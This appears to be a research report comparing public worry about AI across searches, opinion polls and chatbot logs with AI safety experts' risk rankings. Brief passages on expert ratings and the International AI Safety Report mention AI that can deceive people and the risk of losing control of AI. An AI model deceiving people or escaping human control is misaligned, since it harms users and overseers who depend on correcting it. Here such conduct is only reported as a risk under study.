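People who type "how much is ChatGPT Plus" or "cancel ChatGPT subscription" are mostly customers with a practical question, and they can usually get an answer. Prices range widely. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month in 2023, and PPC Land mentions a $200 plan from Perplexity, an AI search company. Some of these searches may come from people who feel they have to pay to keep up at work, but the wording wouldn't show it.

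AI can raise people's electricity bills even if they never use it. Data centres (the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services) need a lot of power at all hours, so grid operators have to pay for more generating capacity, and households bear part of that cost. The clearest American example is PJM, the grid that serves 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, and Washington, DC. Its independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the cost of securing capacity for 2025–26 to data centres, including ones not yet built. Where a grid has spare capacity, however, a large new customer can help to pay for the existing wires and keep other people's rates down.

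A household's use of chatbots hardly affects its share of this. Google estimated in August 2025 that a typical text question to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours and 0.26 millilitres of water. Twenty questions a day for a year would use about two litres of water and 1.75 kilowatt-hours, which costs an American household roughly 30 cents. The true amounts are higher, because Google's figures leave out the training of the model and the water that power stations use, but they would have to be far higher to show up on anyone's bill. Google also pays for the electricity its data centres use, so the 30 cents would not be added directly to the user's electricity bill.

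Water is more of a local problem. A data centre that cools its computers by evaporation can strain a dry town's supply but might go unnoticed beside a large river. A national average doesn't show whether a particular town has a problem, and people there may search for the company's name or the date of a planning meeting instead of anything about AI.

Worry about electricity is hard to find in search data for the same reason. Someone who searches "why is my electric bill so high" may live near a dozen data centres, but a list of phrases containing "AI" will not include that search. Unlike the student or the Google user, they have no setting to look for, and deleting ChatGPT would not lower their bill. The regulators who decide how utilities divide their costs could do something about it.

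### Control or customer support?

There is a good case that most of these searches are ordinary product support. People often look up how to turn off notifications and autoplaying videos, and nobody takes this as a sign of fear. Corbett mentions privacy and the environment as reasons to avoid Google's AI, but opens with the complaint that its summary appears "whether you want it to or not" and cites its sources badly. DuckDuckGo's communications chief says that its AI-written answers are as popular as its filter for removing AI images, so not all of its users are opposed to AI.

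The need for product support explains less well what people do when support fails. Someone who only wanted help with a product would probably stop on learning that the setting didn't exist. Some people instead change search engine, pay for one, or give up a calculator they liked. The dispute over schools fits even less well, because the schools understood what the product did and wanted the authority to refuse part of it. A student worried about a false accusation isn't a customer of the university's detector, so she has no support desk to contact.

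Search Engine Journal explains the move to AI-free search in terms of agency, the sense of being in charge of one's own choices. It cites De Freitas and colleagues (2023), who list a threat to agency among the psychological barriers to trusting AI. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from research on general attitudes to AI, not from asking DuckDuckGo's new users why they came. The same article reports that 57% of people prefer traditional search for information that affects their well-being, but are happy to use AI for easy, low-risk tasks such as finding a plumber. This suggests that people want more control when a mistake would do more harm.

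On balance, the case that people want control is strongest for searches about AI summaries and detectors, where someone else chose the system for them. It is weakest for searches about subscription prices. Privacy searches fall in between, because many people who ask about stored chats chose the chatbot freely and just want to know how it works.

Some searches fit neither reading. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) reports on QuitGPT, a youth-led campaign that urges people to delete ChatGPT and boycott OpenAI because of the company's power, influence and ambitions. A supporter would search for "delete ChatGPT account", as would someone worried about privacy or someone who had opened two accounts by mistake. But the supporter wants to put pressure on the company, not to get help with the product or adjust it.

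A working off switch would be a better test of what people want than any list of search phrases. If Google added one, people who only wanted the summaries gone would use it and stop searching for a way to remove them. People who also object to Google's use of their data or its influence over schools would still have reason to leave Google.

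## What do people say worries them when a survey asks?

In September 2026, about eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for their government to keep AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In the same month, 1% of Americans named the advance of computers or technology as the country's most important problem, according to Gallup's running table of monthly polls, *Most Important Problem*.

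Both pollsters sampled the whole country, so most of the gap probably comes from the difference in their questions. AP-NORC, the polling centre behind the first figure, named the goal and asked how much it mattered, while Gallup asked people to name a problem themselves.

### How the question changes the answer

In a prompted rating, the pollster names a worry and asks how strongly people feel it. When YouGov asked Americans early in 2026 about the effects of technology in general, 84% were very or somewhat concerned about misinformation, 83% about personal privacy, 79% about children's development and 76% about government surveillance. Only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

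People could say they were concerned about all five, and the figures include both strong and mild concern. Of the 41% who were concerned about the end of the human race, only about a third were "very" concerned.

Adults in the AP-NORC poll didn't rate every government goal highly, though. Only about half thought it highly important for the government to promote technological innovation, and slightly fewer said this about competing with China, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

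In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. It found that 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. But Trippenbach and colleagues report that when people ranked AI alongside other problems, they put it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

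The low ranking may understate worry about AI, because a person who fears losing a job to it could reasonably choose "unemployment". Trippenbach and colleagues think people see AI as one of several pressures making life less secure. Their view is plausible, but it also suits a foundation that hopes to win support for regulation by talking about jobs and relationships.

Open questions give people no list of answers to choose from. Gallup asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Its interviewers asked 1,200 adults this by telephone in July 2026, and fewer than 0.5%, or about six people at most, gave an answer about technology (Gallup, 2026).

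People can name more than one problem, but in September the answers added up to 133%, so the average person named about 1.3. A worry that ranked third for everyone would therefore score close to zero. Gallup has no separate category for AI, and it may have counted some answers about AI under "unemployment/jobs". That category got only 1% in September, so it can't include many of them.

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked Americans to rate AI's risks for society, and 57% called them high or very high. Pew then asked this group to give their main reason in their own words. According to *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*, 27% said that AI erodes human skills and connections, 18% mentioned inaccurate information, 17% people's ability to control AI, and 11% crime and other malicious uses. Job loss is not among the four reasons Pew discusses, although most Americans expect AI to reduce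 the number of jobs.

In the same survey, more people expressed a worry when the question named it. The 27% who mentioned skills and connections were about 15% of all adults, since Pew asked only the 57% who saw high risks. But Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports that when Pew named particular abilities, 53% of adults said AI would make people worse at thinking creatively and 50% said the same about forming meaningful relationships. Both sets of answers came from the same survey of 5,023 people in the same week, so a change in the sample or the news can't explain the difference.

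Pollsters also ask people whether they agree with a statement. In July 2023, YouGov asked American voters about the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70% of the 1,001 voters agreed. The AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours regulation, commissioned the poll. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, and agreeing with this one commits them to nothing. A person can also agree with it while thinking that extinction is very unlikely.

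People's tendency to agree with survey statements doesn't fully explain their support for caution. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully, to manage its risks, and developing it rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach.

### Pace, jobs and privacy in 2026

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said so, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it too slow. Pew had asked 5,119 adults a similar question in February, but let them say they weren't sure. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% answered "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% were unsure. The extra option seems to have drawn people from the other two answers and left "too quickly" almost unchanged, though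 opinion may also have shifted in the seven months between the polls. YouGov (2026) reports a May poll in which 71% said AI was developing too fast.

It is less clear that Americans have become more worried since 2023. The share who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to 52% in summer 2023. It has barely moved since, and was 52% again in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center (2026). The share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

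Gallup found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. The figure was 70% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Pew's 71%, mentioned earlier, isn't directly comparable with Gallup's figure because Pew asked about a longer period and let people say they weren't sure, which 14% did.

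These are predictions, and people can predict something without being troubled by it. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) tested this with 1,100 people in Germany in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next decade and had each person rate 15 at random, giving roughly 230 ratings per statement. People's ratings of how good or bad an outcome would be depended on the benefits and risks they saw in it, and had no significant link to how likely they thought it was.

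Fewer people worry about their own work. In a late 2024 YouGov survey reported by MarketingProfs, 72% of Americans were not concerned that AI would take their job or reduce their hours. YouGov also found that the share of people expecting AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell between March 2025 and a later poll that year, while the share worried about AI ending the human race rose. A single measure of overall concern about AI would hide these opposite changes.

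Privacy is one of the most widely shared worries. In Pew's February survey, 71% of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and only 3% expected AI to make it more secure. This is also a prediction, but about people's own information, so it is probably closer to a personal worry than a forecast about national employment is.

### Who worries more?

Young Americans use chatbots more than older Americans do, but they are more pessimistic about AI. In Pew's February survey, 48% of adults under 30 thought AI would have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in a year, the largest increase in any age group.

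Polls give conflicting results on whether younger people are also more worried about jobs. Quinnipiac found that Generation Z (roughly, people born from 1997 onwards) was the most pessimistic generation. But in Gallup's survey, 75% of adults under 30 expected fewer jobs, compared with 84% of those aged 45 to 59. CBS News (2026) also found that younger people were less likely to expect job losses. The polls use different age groups, and small groups have large margins of error, so the question remains open.

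Democrats and Republicans differ on some questions. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, but the parties hardly differed on the importance of human control or protecting workers. The gap over speed may be recent or may depend on the poll, since YouGov found only a small gap in late May, when 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said "too quickly". In Seismic's five countries, women and people on lower incomes were more concerned about AI's negative effects than respondents overall.

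Attitudes to AI differ widely between countries, though the evidence is uneven. A 2021 study by Kelley and colleagues, as described by Brauner and colleagues, surveyed more than 10,000 people in eight countries. Respondents in the United States, Canada and Australia mostly expressed worry, while those in India, Brazil and Nigeria were more excited. South Koreans stood out for seeing AI as useful.

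That study came out before ChatGPT, and Brazil no longer seems to fit the pattern. In a Pew survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, about half of adults in Brazil were more concerned than excited about AI, similar to the share in the United States, Italy, Australia and Greece. In South Korea the figure was 16%. People in rich countries are therefore not consistently more worried about AI than people in poorer ones.

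There is less evidence on how AI ranks among other problems outside the United States and Europe. Gallup put its open question to about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries in 2025. The economy was the most common answer worldwide, while Americans most often named politics, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). This suggests that AI is not the leading concern in most places, but some people who said "the economy" may have been thinking of jobs that AI could replace.

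Academic research has a similar geographical bias. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. The United States accounted for 28% of them, China for 8%, and India and South Korea for just under 6% each. The reviewers were surprised to find almost no empirical work on attitudes to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks), the kind of system that worries many safety researchers most.

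### Extinction and loss of control

The 70% agreement in 2023 is now old, and the closest recent equivalent for the whole United States is AP-NORC's finding on human control. But the two questions are quite different, because AP-NORC's did not mention extinction, and "human control" could mean anything from preventing a machine takeover to having a doctor check a diagnosis.

A survey at a Harvard talk in March 2026 did reuse the exact 2023 wording. The talk was based on a book that argues superhuman AI would kill everyone. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after, 93% agreed beforehand and 96% afterwards. They had chosen to attend, and the speaker was one of the study's two authors, so these results don't show what the country thinks. In a 2024 survey of 273 students by Harvard's undergraduate association, about 40% agreed.

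Questions about extinction itself produce lower figures than the statement did. YouGov found in April 2023 that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, though at least four other possible causes worried more people. The figure was 36% in late 2024 and rose during 2025. The 41% from early 2026 is for any technology, so it isn't directly comparable, but the figures don't show a steady rise in concern as AI has progressed.

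Concern about loss of control is higher, at around 60% in various polls, according to Trippenbach and colleagues. Yet very few people in these results mention it unprompted.

| What the pollster mentions | Result |
|---|---|
| Keeping AI under human control | About 80% of Americans call it extremely or very important (2026) |
| Loss of control of AI | Around 60% are concerned, in various polls |
| The risks of AI, but no particular risk | About 10% of Americans mention control (2025) |
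| The country's problems, but not AI | 1% of Americans mention technology (2026) |

The third figure is Pew's 17%, recalculated as a share of all adults. Even that probably overstates fear of machines escaping human control, because Pew's example of an answer in this category came from a man who thought society would be too slow to regulate AI. But some people clearly were thinking of machines. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that a notable share of the open-ended answers mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

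The differences in date and wording between the polls in the table seem too small to explain a fall from 80% to 1%. A likelier reason is that many people have an opinion about loss of control but seldom think about it. When a pollster brings it up, they can recall a film or a news report and sincerely say that it worries them, but otherwise they think of prices, immigration or the government.

People who think AI is likely to make humanity extinct seldom treat it as a priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), Jain reports on a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from late May to early June 2026. In the poll, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two.

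That leaves about 2% of voters who both thought AI was likely to end humanity and put it in their top two priorities. About 7% of those who thought extinction likely ranked AI that high, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding makes these figures rough, but expecting extinction seems to have made very little difference to whether voters treated AI as a priority.

Indifference is only one possible explanation. Jain's figures don't show when these voters thought extinction would happen, and someone who expects it in 300 years might reasonably worry more about immediate problems such as rent. Voters may also choose issues they think politicians can help with. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and in Pew's February survey 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate it. Some may simply have ticked "likely" without a settled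 belief. A follow-up question asking when and how they expected extinction to happen would help separate these groups.

### Do people hide their worries about AI?

Surveys would understate concern about AI if people were embarrassed to admit it. *Public Anxieties About AI* (2024), a UK study, claims that embarrassment has this effect when people talk in groups. In five focus groups of ten people each, 86% of participants said at first that they had no significant concerns about AI. In an anonymous questionnaire that 867 people then completed, 91% agreed that AI was a significant threat to jobs in their industry, and 88% were concerned about data privacy. Of the 53 people who also volunteered for interviews, 72% brought up job losses.

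The design doesn't show that anonymity caused the difference, because the group discussions and the questionnaire had different samples and questions. Group participants discussed their concerns freely, while questionnaire respondents said how far they agreed with ready-made worries.

The focus group participants' later answers are a bigger problem for the claim. After the moderators gave examples of harm from AI, including job losses, 88% of participants said they were worried after all. They said this aloud, in front of the same people as before, so anonymity can't have been the reason. They may have relaxed as the session went on, as the study suggests, but the examples had also given them something specific to worry about. One participant said, "I didn't think it was a real concern before", which sounds more like someone who had just learned of a problem than someone who had been hiding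 a fear.

The study's numbers are also inconsistent. It sometimes gives the share of participants without concerns as 85%, which is impossible with 50 people, and elsewhere reports that 40% openly discussed anxieties at the start. It describes the questionnaire's scale as running from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 6 for "strongly agree", but interprets the median answer of 1 on job loss as strong agreement. Either the description of the scale is wrong or most people strongly disagreed.

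Social pressure could still keep people quiet, for example in a company whose managers are enthusiastic about AI. A fair test would ask everyone the same questions and randomly assign them to answer either aloud in a group or in private. The British study is better evidence that examples make people report more worry.

### Where surveys and searches agree

Survey responses and searches match most closely on jobs and least closely on skills and relationships. For some other concerns, how closely they match depends on the survey question.

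| Concern | Surveys | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 70% to 79% of Americans expect fewer jobs; far fewer fear for their own | First among British worries in one study, last of five American categories in another |
| Privacy | 71% of Americans expect their information to be less secure | High in the American study, lower in the British one |
| Misinformation and fakes | 84% of Americans are concerned, for technology in general | Fewer searches about scams and deepfakes than about jobs in Britain |
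| Skills and relationships | The top reason Americans give for seeing high risks | No category in either study |
| Children | 79% of Americans are concerned, for technology in general | Homework and exams; sharp rises for "AI suicide" after reported deaths |
| Control and regulation | About 80% of Americans call human control highly important | "AI regulation" prominent in one study, near zero in another |
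| Extinction | 27% to 46% of Americans, depending on the question | Very few, even after public warnings |

Searches and survey answers about jobs match less closely than they seem to, because someone who searches for "AI-proof jobs" is probably thinking about their own future or their child's, not the total number of jobs in the country. A worried minority could push searches for that phrase to a record even if most workers felt safe.

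Searches about extinction contradict the prompted polls but match the answers to open questions. This makes sense, because people have to think of the subject themselves before they search for it or name it to an interviewer. The results on control and regulation are harder to interpret, because the search term "AI regulation" doesn't closely match what people mean by human control.

The worry about skills and relationships would be easy to miss with search data alone. A teacher who thinks her pupils are losing the ability to write may never search for it, but she can mention it if a pollster asks why she thinks AI is risky.

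## What do records of chatbot conversations add?

Chat records can show why someone asked a question, which search counts can't. Someone who asks a chatbot whether AI will take her job may also explain what prompted the question. Chat records also include questions that people now ask chatbots instead of search engines. But companies release very few of these records, and most studies of them sort chats by what people want done, not by what worries them.

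### Why companies keep logs private

In August 2006 AOL, then a large American internet company, published 20 million searches to help researchers. More than 650,000 people had made the searches over three months. AOL had replaced each user's name with a number, but it used the same number for all of a person's searches, so anyone could read them together. Reporters at *The New York Times* identified user 4417749 as a widow named Thelma Arnold from her searches, which included landscapers in her town in Georgia and several people who shared her surname. AOL took the file down within days, but people had already copied it, and it is still available.

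Search companies have seldom released individual logs since. Removing names doesn't make them anonymous, because the series of searches by one person that makes a log useful to researchers can also identify that person. Chats are riskier still, since people write in full sentences and paste in letters and CVs.

### How researchers get hold of chats

The newest large study avoids this risk by keeping the chats from the researchers. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations held between 25 April and 9 May 2026 on Claude.ai, the website of Anthropic's chatbot. The Stanford researchers wrote questions about the conversations, such as how much harm a mistake in the task could do. Anthropic then ran these through Clio, a tool it introduced in 2024 that uses a language model to answer the questions for each conversation and group similar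 conversations. The researchers received only each group's size, its description and statistics about it. This protected users, but it also meant the researchers couldn't open a conversation to check whether the model had labelled it correctly.

OpenAI does something similar with ChatGPT. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (September 2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues had a language model sort messages into 24 topics without anyone reading them. OpenAI now publishes this kind of data regularly as Signals. According to its notes on the method, OpenAI began with 100,000 messages from each month and added random noise to the totals so that nobody could trace them to a particular message. The latest update, *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September 2026.

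Users can also share their own records. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (a different study with the same main title), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their full ChatGPT histories, 202,590 conversations in all. They recruited through a website for small online jobs, so their participants were mostly young and comfortable with computers.

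Two older public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, each contain about a million conversations. WildChat's conversations came from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for agreeing to share their chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M was collected from a website where visitors could try out and compare chatbots. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that both attracted technical users, because most people use the ordinary ChatGPT site.

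### What people use chatbots for

Most chatbot use is fairly mundane. These are some of the shares that Chatterji and colleagues found for ChatGPT in the year to mid-2025:

| Use | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Practical guidance, including tutoring (10.2%) | 28.3% |
| Writing, including editing (10.6%) and translation (4.5%) | 28.1% |
| Seeking information | 21.3% |
| Computer programming | 4.2% |
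| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |

By the end of the period, 73% of messages were unrelated to work. The same three uses were still the most common in August 2026, when OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) put images and other media, the fastest-growing use, at 7.8% of messages.

These broad categories leave out detail. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used software to group conversations by subject without fixed categories, health was the largest group in India (8.0%) and Brazil (9.2%), and translation between Urdu and English was the largest in Pakistan (7.2%). *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), another study of donated histories, found that 43.3% of the conversations in which people treated ChatGPT as a companion were role play and 24.3% were about mental health.

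A few heavy users can also distort the totals. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) reports that story writing is the most common task in WildChat if every conversation counts, but not if each internet address counts only once. Counts of worries about AI would have the same problem, since one frightened person might return to the subject every night.

### Does anyone count questions about AI?

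The closest evidence, on jobs, comes from Shao and colleagues. They used Clio to find conversations in which the user discussed or asked about the effect of AI, automation or technology on work. There were 17,004, or 6.8% of the total. Clio then rated each user's outlook from 1 (very pessimistic) to 5 (very optimistic). About 63% scored 4 or 5, and only 2.2% scored 1 or 2, which is roughly 370 conversations out of nearly 250,000 overall.

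The scores don't establish that few Claude users worry about work, because the middle score, which 34.6% received, covers people who are uncertain as well as people with mixed views. A translator who asks whether she should retrain, without saying what she expects to happen, would probably get a 3. Someone writing a cheerful sales pitch for automation software might get a 5.

The 6.8% figure is also uncertain. To test each of their questions, the researchers labelled ten random WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with a model's. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, so the researchers reworded the questions until all ten matched. But ten is a small sample for such an uncommon subject. If 6.8% of WildChat conversations were about AI and work, a random ten would have about an even chance of including none.

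As with AI detectors, a small error rate can greatly inflate the apparent share of a rare subject. If only 1% of conversations were about the subject, and the filter caught 90% of those but wrongly picked out 6% of the rest, it would report a share of 6.8%. Nothing suggests that Clio's filter was this bad, but the published checks can't rule it out.

OpenAI's topics are less helpful because they describe what the user wants the chatbot to do. If Marta, the payroll manager from the earlier example, asked ChatGPT whether AI would take her job, the classifier would probably file the message under "specific info", along with questions about Marie Curie. OpenAI has a topic for "asking about the model", but its examples are questions like "Who made you?", and the published totals merge it with "other" and "unclear". OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) mentions a newer classifier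 with 53 categories but doesn't list them.

No published study seems to count how often people ask chatbots about AI's dangers or about what happens to their data. People write about both online. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) quotes one person who was "genuinely terrified" after following experts on AI risk, and another who wanted to know whether "embarrassing chats ever disappear". Perhaps people share these fears with other people instead of chatbots, or perhaps they share them with both and researchers haven't checked.

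### How to count worries in chats

A study could look into this with existing methods. It should sample people first, then take the same number of conversations from each, so that heavy users don't dominate the sample. The histories that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected might suit a first attempt, since the pair plan to give academic researchers controlled access.

A language model would then label each conversation by subject and by purpose. The subjects would be the user's own job, the dangers of AI, privacy, and how the model works. Labelling the purpose would prevent a pupil's essay on killer robots from being counted as fear of them.

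People would have to check the model's labels, including on conversations it had not flagged. Mireshghallah and colleagues, for example, checked 20 conversations from each category their model had assigned. This shows how often the model was right when it applied a label, but not how many conversations it missed. Two people checking separately would be better than one, because they will sometimes disagree about what counts as a worry.

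The corrected total would then be:

estimated total = F × p + U × m

Here F is the number of conversations the model flags, and p is the share of those that the readers confirm. U is the number it doesn't flag, and m is the share of those that the readers think it should have flagged.

Suppose the model flags 2,000 out of 100,000 conversations and the readers confirm 60% of the ones they check, which implies that 1,200 were flagged correctly. The readers also check 5,000 of the other 98,000 and find five that the model missed, which implies about 98 missed in all. The estimate is then about 1,300 conversations, or 1.3%, compared with the model's 2%. Because the readers found only five missed conversations, the true number missed could plausibly be from about 30 to 230, and the study should report that range.

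The correction can be much larger. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a model to identify conversations in which people expressed feelings or reflections. By the end of the period they studied, it flagged about a fifth of conversations in every country. When one of them checked a sample by hand, only 35% of the flagged conversations fit the description, though the model caught 78% of those that did. They describe their figure of a fifth as an upper bound, and if those rates held across the whole collection, the corrected share would be about 9%.

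### Saying one thing and typing another?

Pew found that most Americans expect AI to make their personal information less secure, yet people tell chatbots a great deal about themselves. To measure this, Mireshghallah and colleagues took 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, no more than one from each internet address, and had GPT-4 label the task and any sensitive subjects. They checked the labels by hand and found the task labels about 89% accurate and the subject labels 87%, after dropping the least accurate categories. They also used commercial software to detect personal details such as names, email addresses and phone numbers.

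The software found personal details in more than 70% of queries, even though WildChat's creators had already tried to remove them. Almost 15% of queries touched on a sensitive subject that such software doesn't detect, such as sexual preferences or drug use. Personal details also appeared in tasks that sound harmless, including 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests, probably because people paste in whole documents without removing the names.

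The 70% figure overstates the problem. Many of the details were people's names, and some of those belonged to characters in stories. The software also mistook pieces of code for web addresses, and none of the international bank account numbers it reported was real (most were access keys for online services, which are also private). But some of the details were serious, including a real passport number.

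The people who type such things may not be the same people who say in polls that they worry about privacy, so the chats don't show that the worry is insincere. WildChat's users had agreed to share their chats, and Mireshghallah and colleagues note that the set-up may have drawn people with sensitive or forbidden requests.

People also share personal details because they need an answer. One researcher on the four-country study read 400 conversations labelled as expressive, 100 from each country, and found that nearly all contained a request. One user listed their symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does. Another described paying a large sum to an online seller who then stopped replying. Neither could have got useful advice without giving the details. Such users probably still care about privacy, just as a patient who undresses for a doctor still cares who sees them naked,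 although a chatbot company has fewer duties of confidentiality than a doctor.

Some users may not know who can read their chats. Mireshghallah and colleagues leave open whether people knowingly traded privacy for a free chatbot or were unaware of the risk. Others may know and take precautions that can't be seen in a log, such as leaving out details or changing names. If a manager changes an employee's name before asking for help with a warning letter, the software will still detect a name and count it as a disclosure.

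A fairer test would ask the same people both questions, as the questionnaire in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) does. It covers whether users feel uneasy about their privacy with a chatbot and whether they edit what they type, for example by changing names. Comparing such answers with chats donated by the same people would show whether those who worry actually disclose less.

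### The people who aren't in the logs

Chat logs leave out everyone who avoids chatbots. About 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues, and OpenAI reported more than a billion users in August 2026. Most people in the world still don't use ChatGPT, though many of them have no strong feelings about AI or use a different product.

The gap between chatbot users and all adults could be large. If 40% of a country's adults use chatbots, and 20% of users and 50% of non-users are worried about AI, then 38% of all adults are worried (0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 50%). Even a perfect analysis of every chat would give a figure of only 20%, because it would leave out non-users.

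Chatbot users in some countries may also be more worried about AI than non-users. Young Americans, for example, use chatbots more than older Americans and are gloomier about AI. Researchers can't settle this from logs, but they could with a survey that asks people about both their worries and their chatbot use.

Privacy is the worry these sources are most likely to understate. OpenAI (2026) excludes from Signals anyone who has opted out of having their data used for training or who gives their age as under 18. The opt-out is a privacy setting, so Signals is missing people who cared enough about privacy to use it. WildChat includes only people who agreed to let researchers publish their chats, and the donated histories come from people who accepted money for theirs.

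Selection can distort trends too. A supporter of the QuitGPT boycott who deletes her account disappears from later months of data. If many worried users did the same, the share of conversations expressing worry would fall, and it would look as if people were becoming less worried about AI.

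## What do AI safety researchers put first?

AI safety researchers publish their priorities, so identifying them takes less guesswork than inferring public worry from search counts. But the experts don't agree on an order. When Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to pick the three AI risks that concerned them most, only 26.8% picked the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks.

### Rating 24 risks

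Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times without meeting. After each round, the organisers show everyone the spread of anonymous answers and the reasons behind them, and each expert can revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. Repeating the questions helps to separate real disagreements from differences in how people understood a definition. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts finished all three.

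The 24 risks came from a catalogue that condensed 74 earlier lists. They include discrimination, fraud, unemployment and environmental damage as well as misalignment and weapons, so the study did not exclude the more familiar worries from the start.

To rate severity and likelihood, each expert spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely each level was within five years. These five risks had the highest average severity, assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are:

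| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (AI that can, for example, deceive people or design weapons) | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks (people using AI to attack others) | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race that rewards releasing unsafe systems) | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

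False information and dangerous capabilities have almost the same average rating, but experts give dangerous capabilities a much higher chance of catastrophe. For example, an expert who gives equal chances to level 3 and level 4 harm has an average of 3.5 and sees no chance of catastrophe (level 5). Another who gives a 25% chance to each level from 2 to 5 also has an average of 3.5, but sees a 25% chance of catastrophe. People who care most about the worst case would therefore rank false information well below dangerous capabilities, while people who go by the average would rank them about equally.

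"Catastrophe" here could still mean a loss of US$100 billion. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths, with probability estimates for 2030 ranging from 0.01% to 0.35%.

The experts also rated each risk assuming that governments and companies take practical, affordable precautions. The chance of catastrophe from misalignment then fell by about eight percentage points to 9%, while the chance from inequality and unemployment was 11%. The gap is small, and the financial threshold may favour economic harms, but these experts did not treat unemployment as minor compared with misalignment.

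The experts used a separate five-point scale to rate how vulnerable seven kinds of people and organisations and 14 industries were. They judged AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, and companies that supply computing power and data the least vulnerable. They gave most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks to governments and to the developers of general-purpose AI.

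Experts rated severity, likelihood and vulnerability only for risks in their own fields, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. This is a drawback, since people may choose a field because they already think it matters. The question about the top three concerns avoids this problem because every expert saw all 24 risks. The next most common choices after weapons and cyberattacks were power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each).

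If the experts had picked at random, 12.5% of them would have chosen each risk. About twice that share chose the leading risk, so nearly three quarters left it out. Misalignment is not in the top five in this ranking or the one for severity, although the definition of dangerous capabilities partly covers it.

The panel probably worries more about AI than other experts do. The researchers invited 826 people, directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them took part. Others volunteered. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the data or analysis.

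### What large groups have agreed on

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. Malicious use includes scams, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable answers and loss of control. Systemic risks are the effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and choose for themselves. The report doesn't rank these, and no risk dominates it. Loss of control takes up about eight of the roughly 50 pages on risks, and the labour market about five.

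Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind commented on drafts, but the independent writing team made the final decisions. The team used evidence published before December 2025 and concluded that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control.

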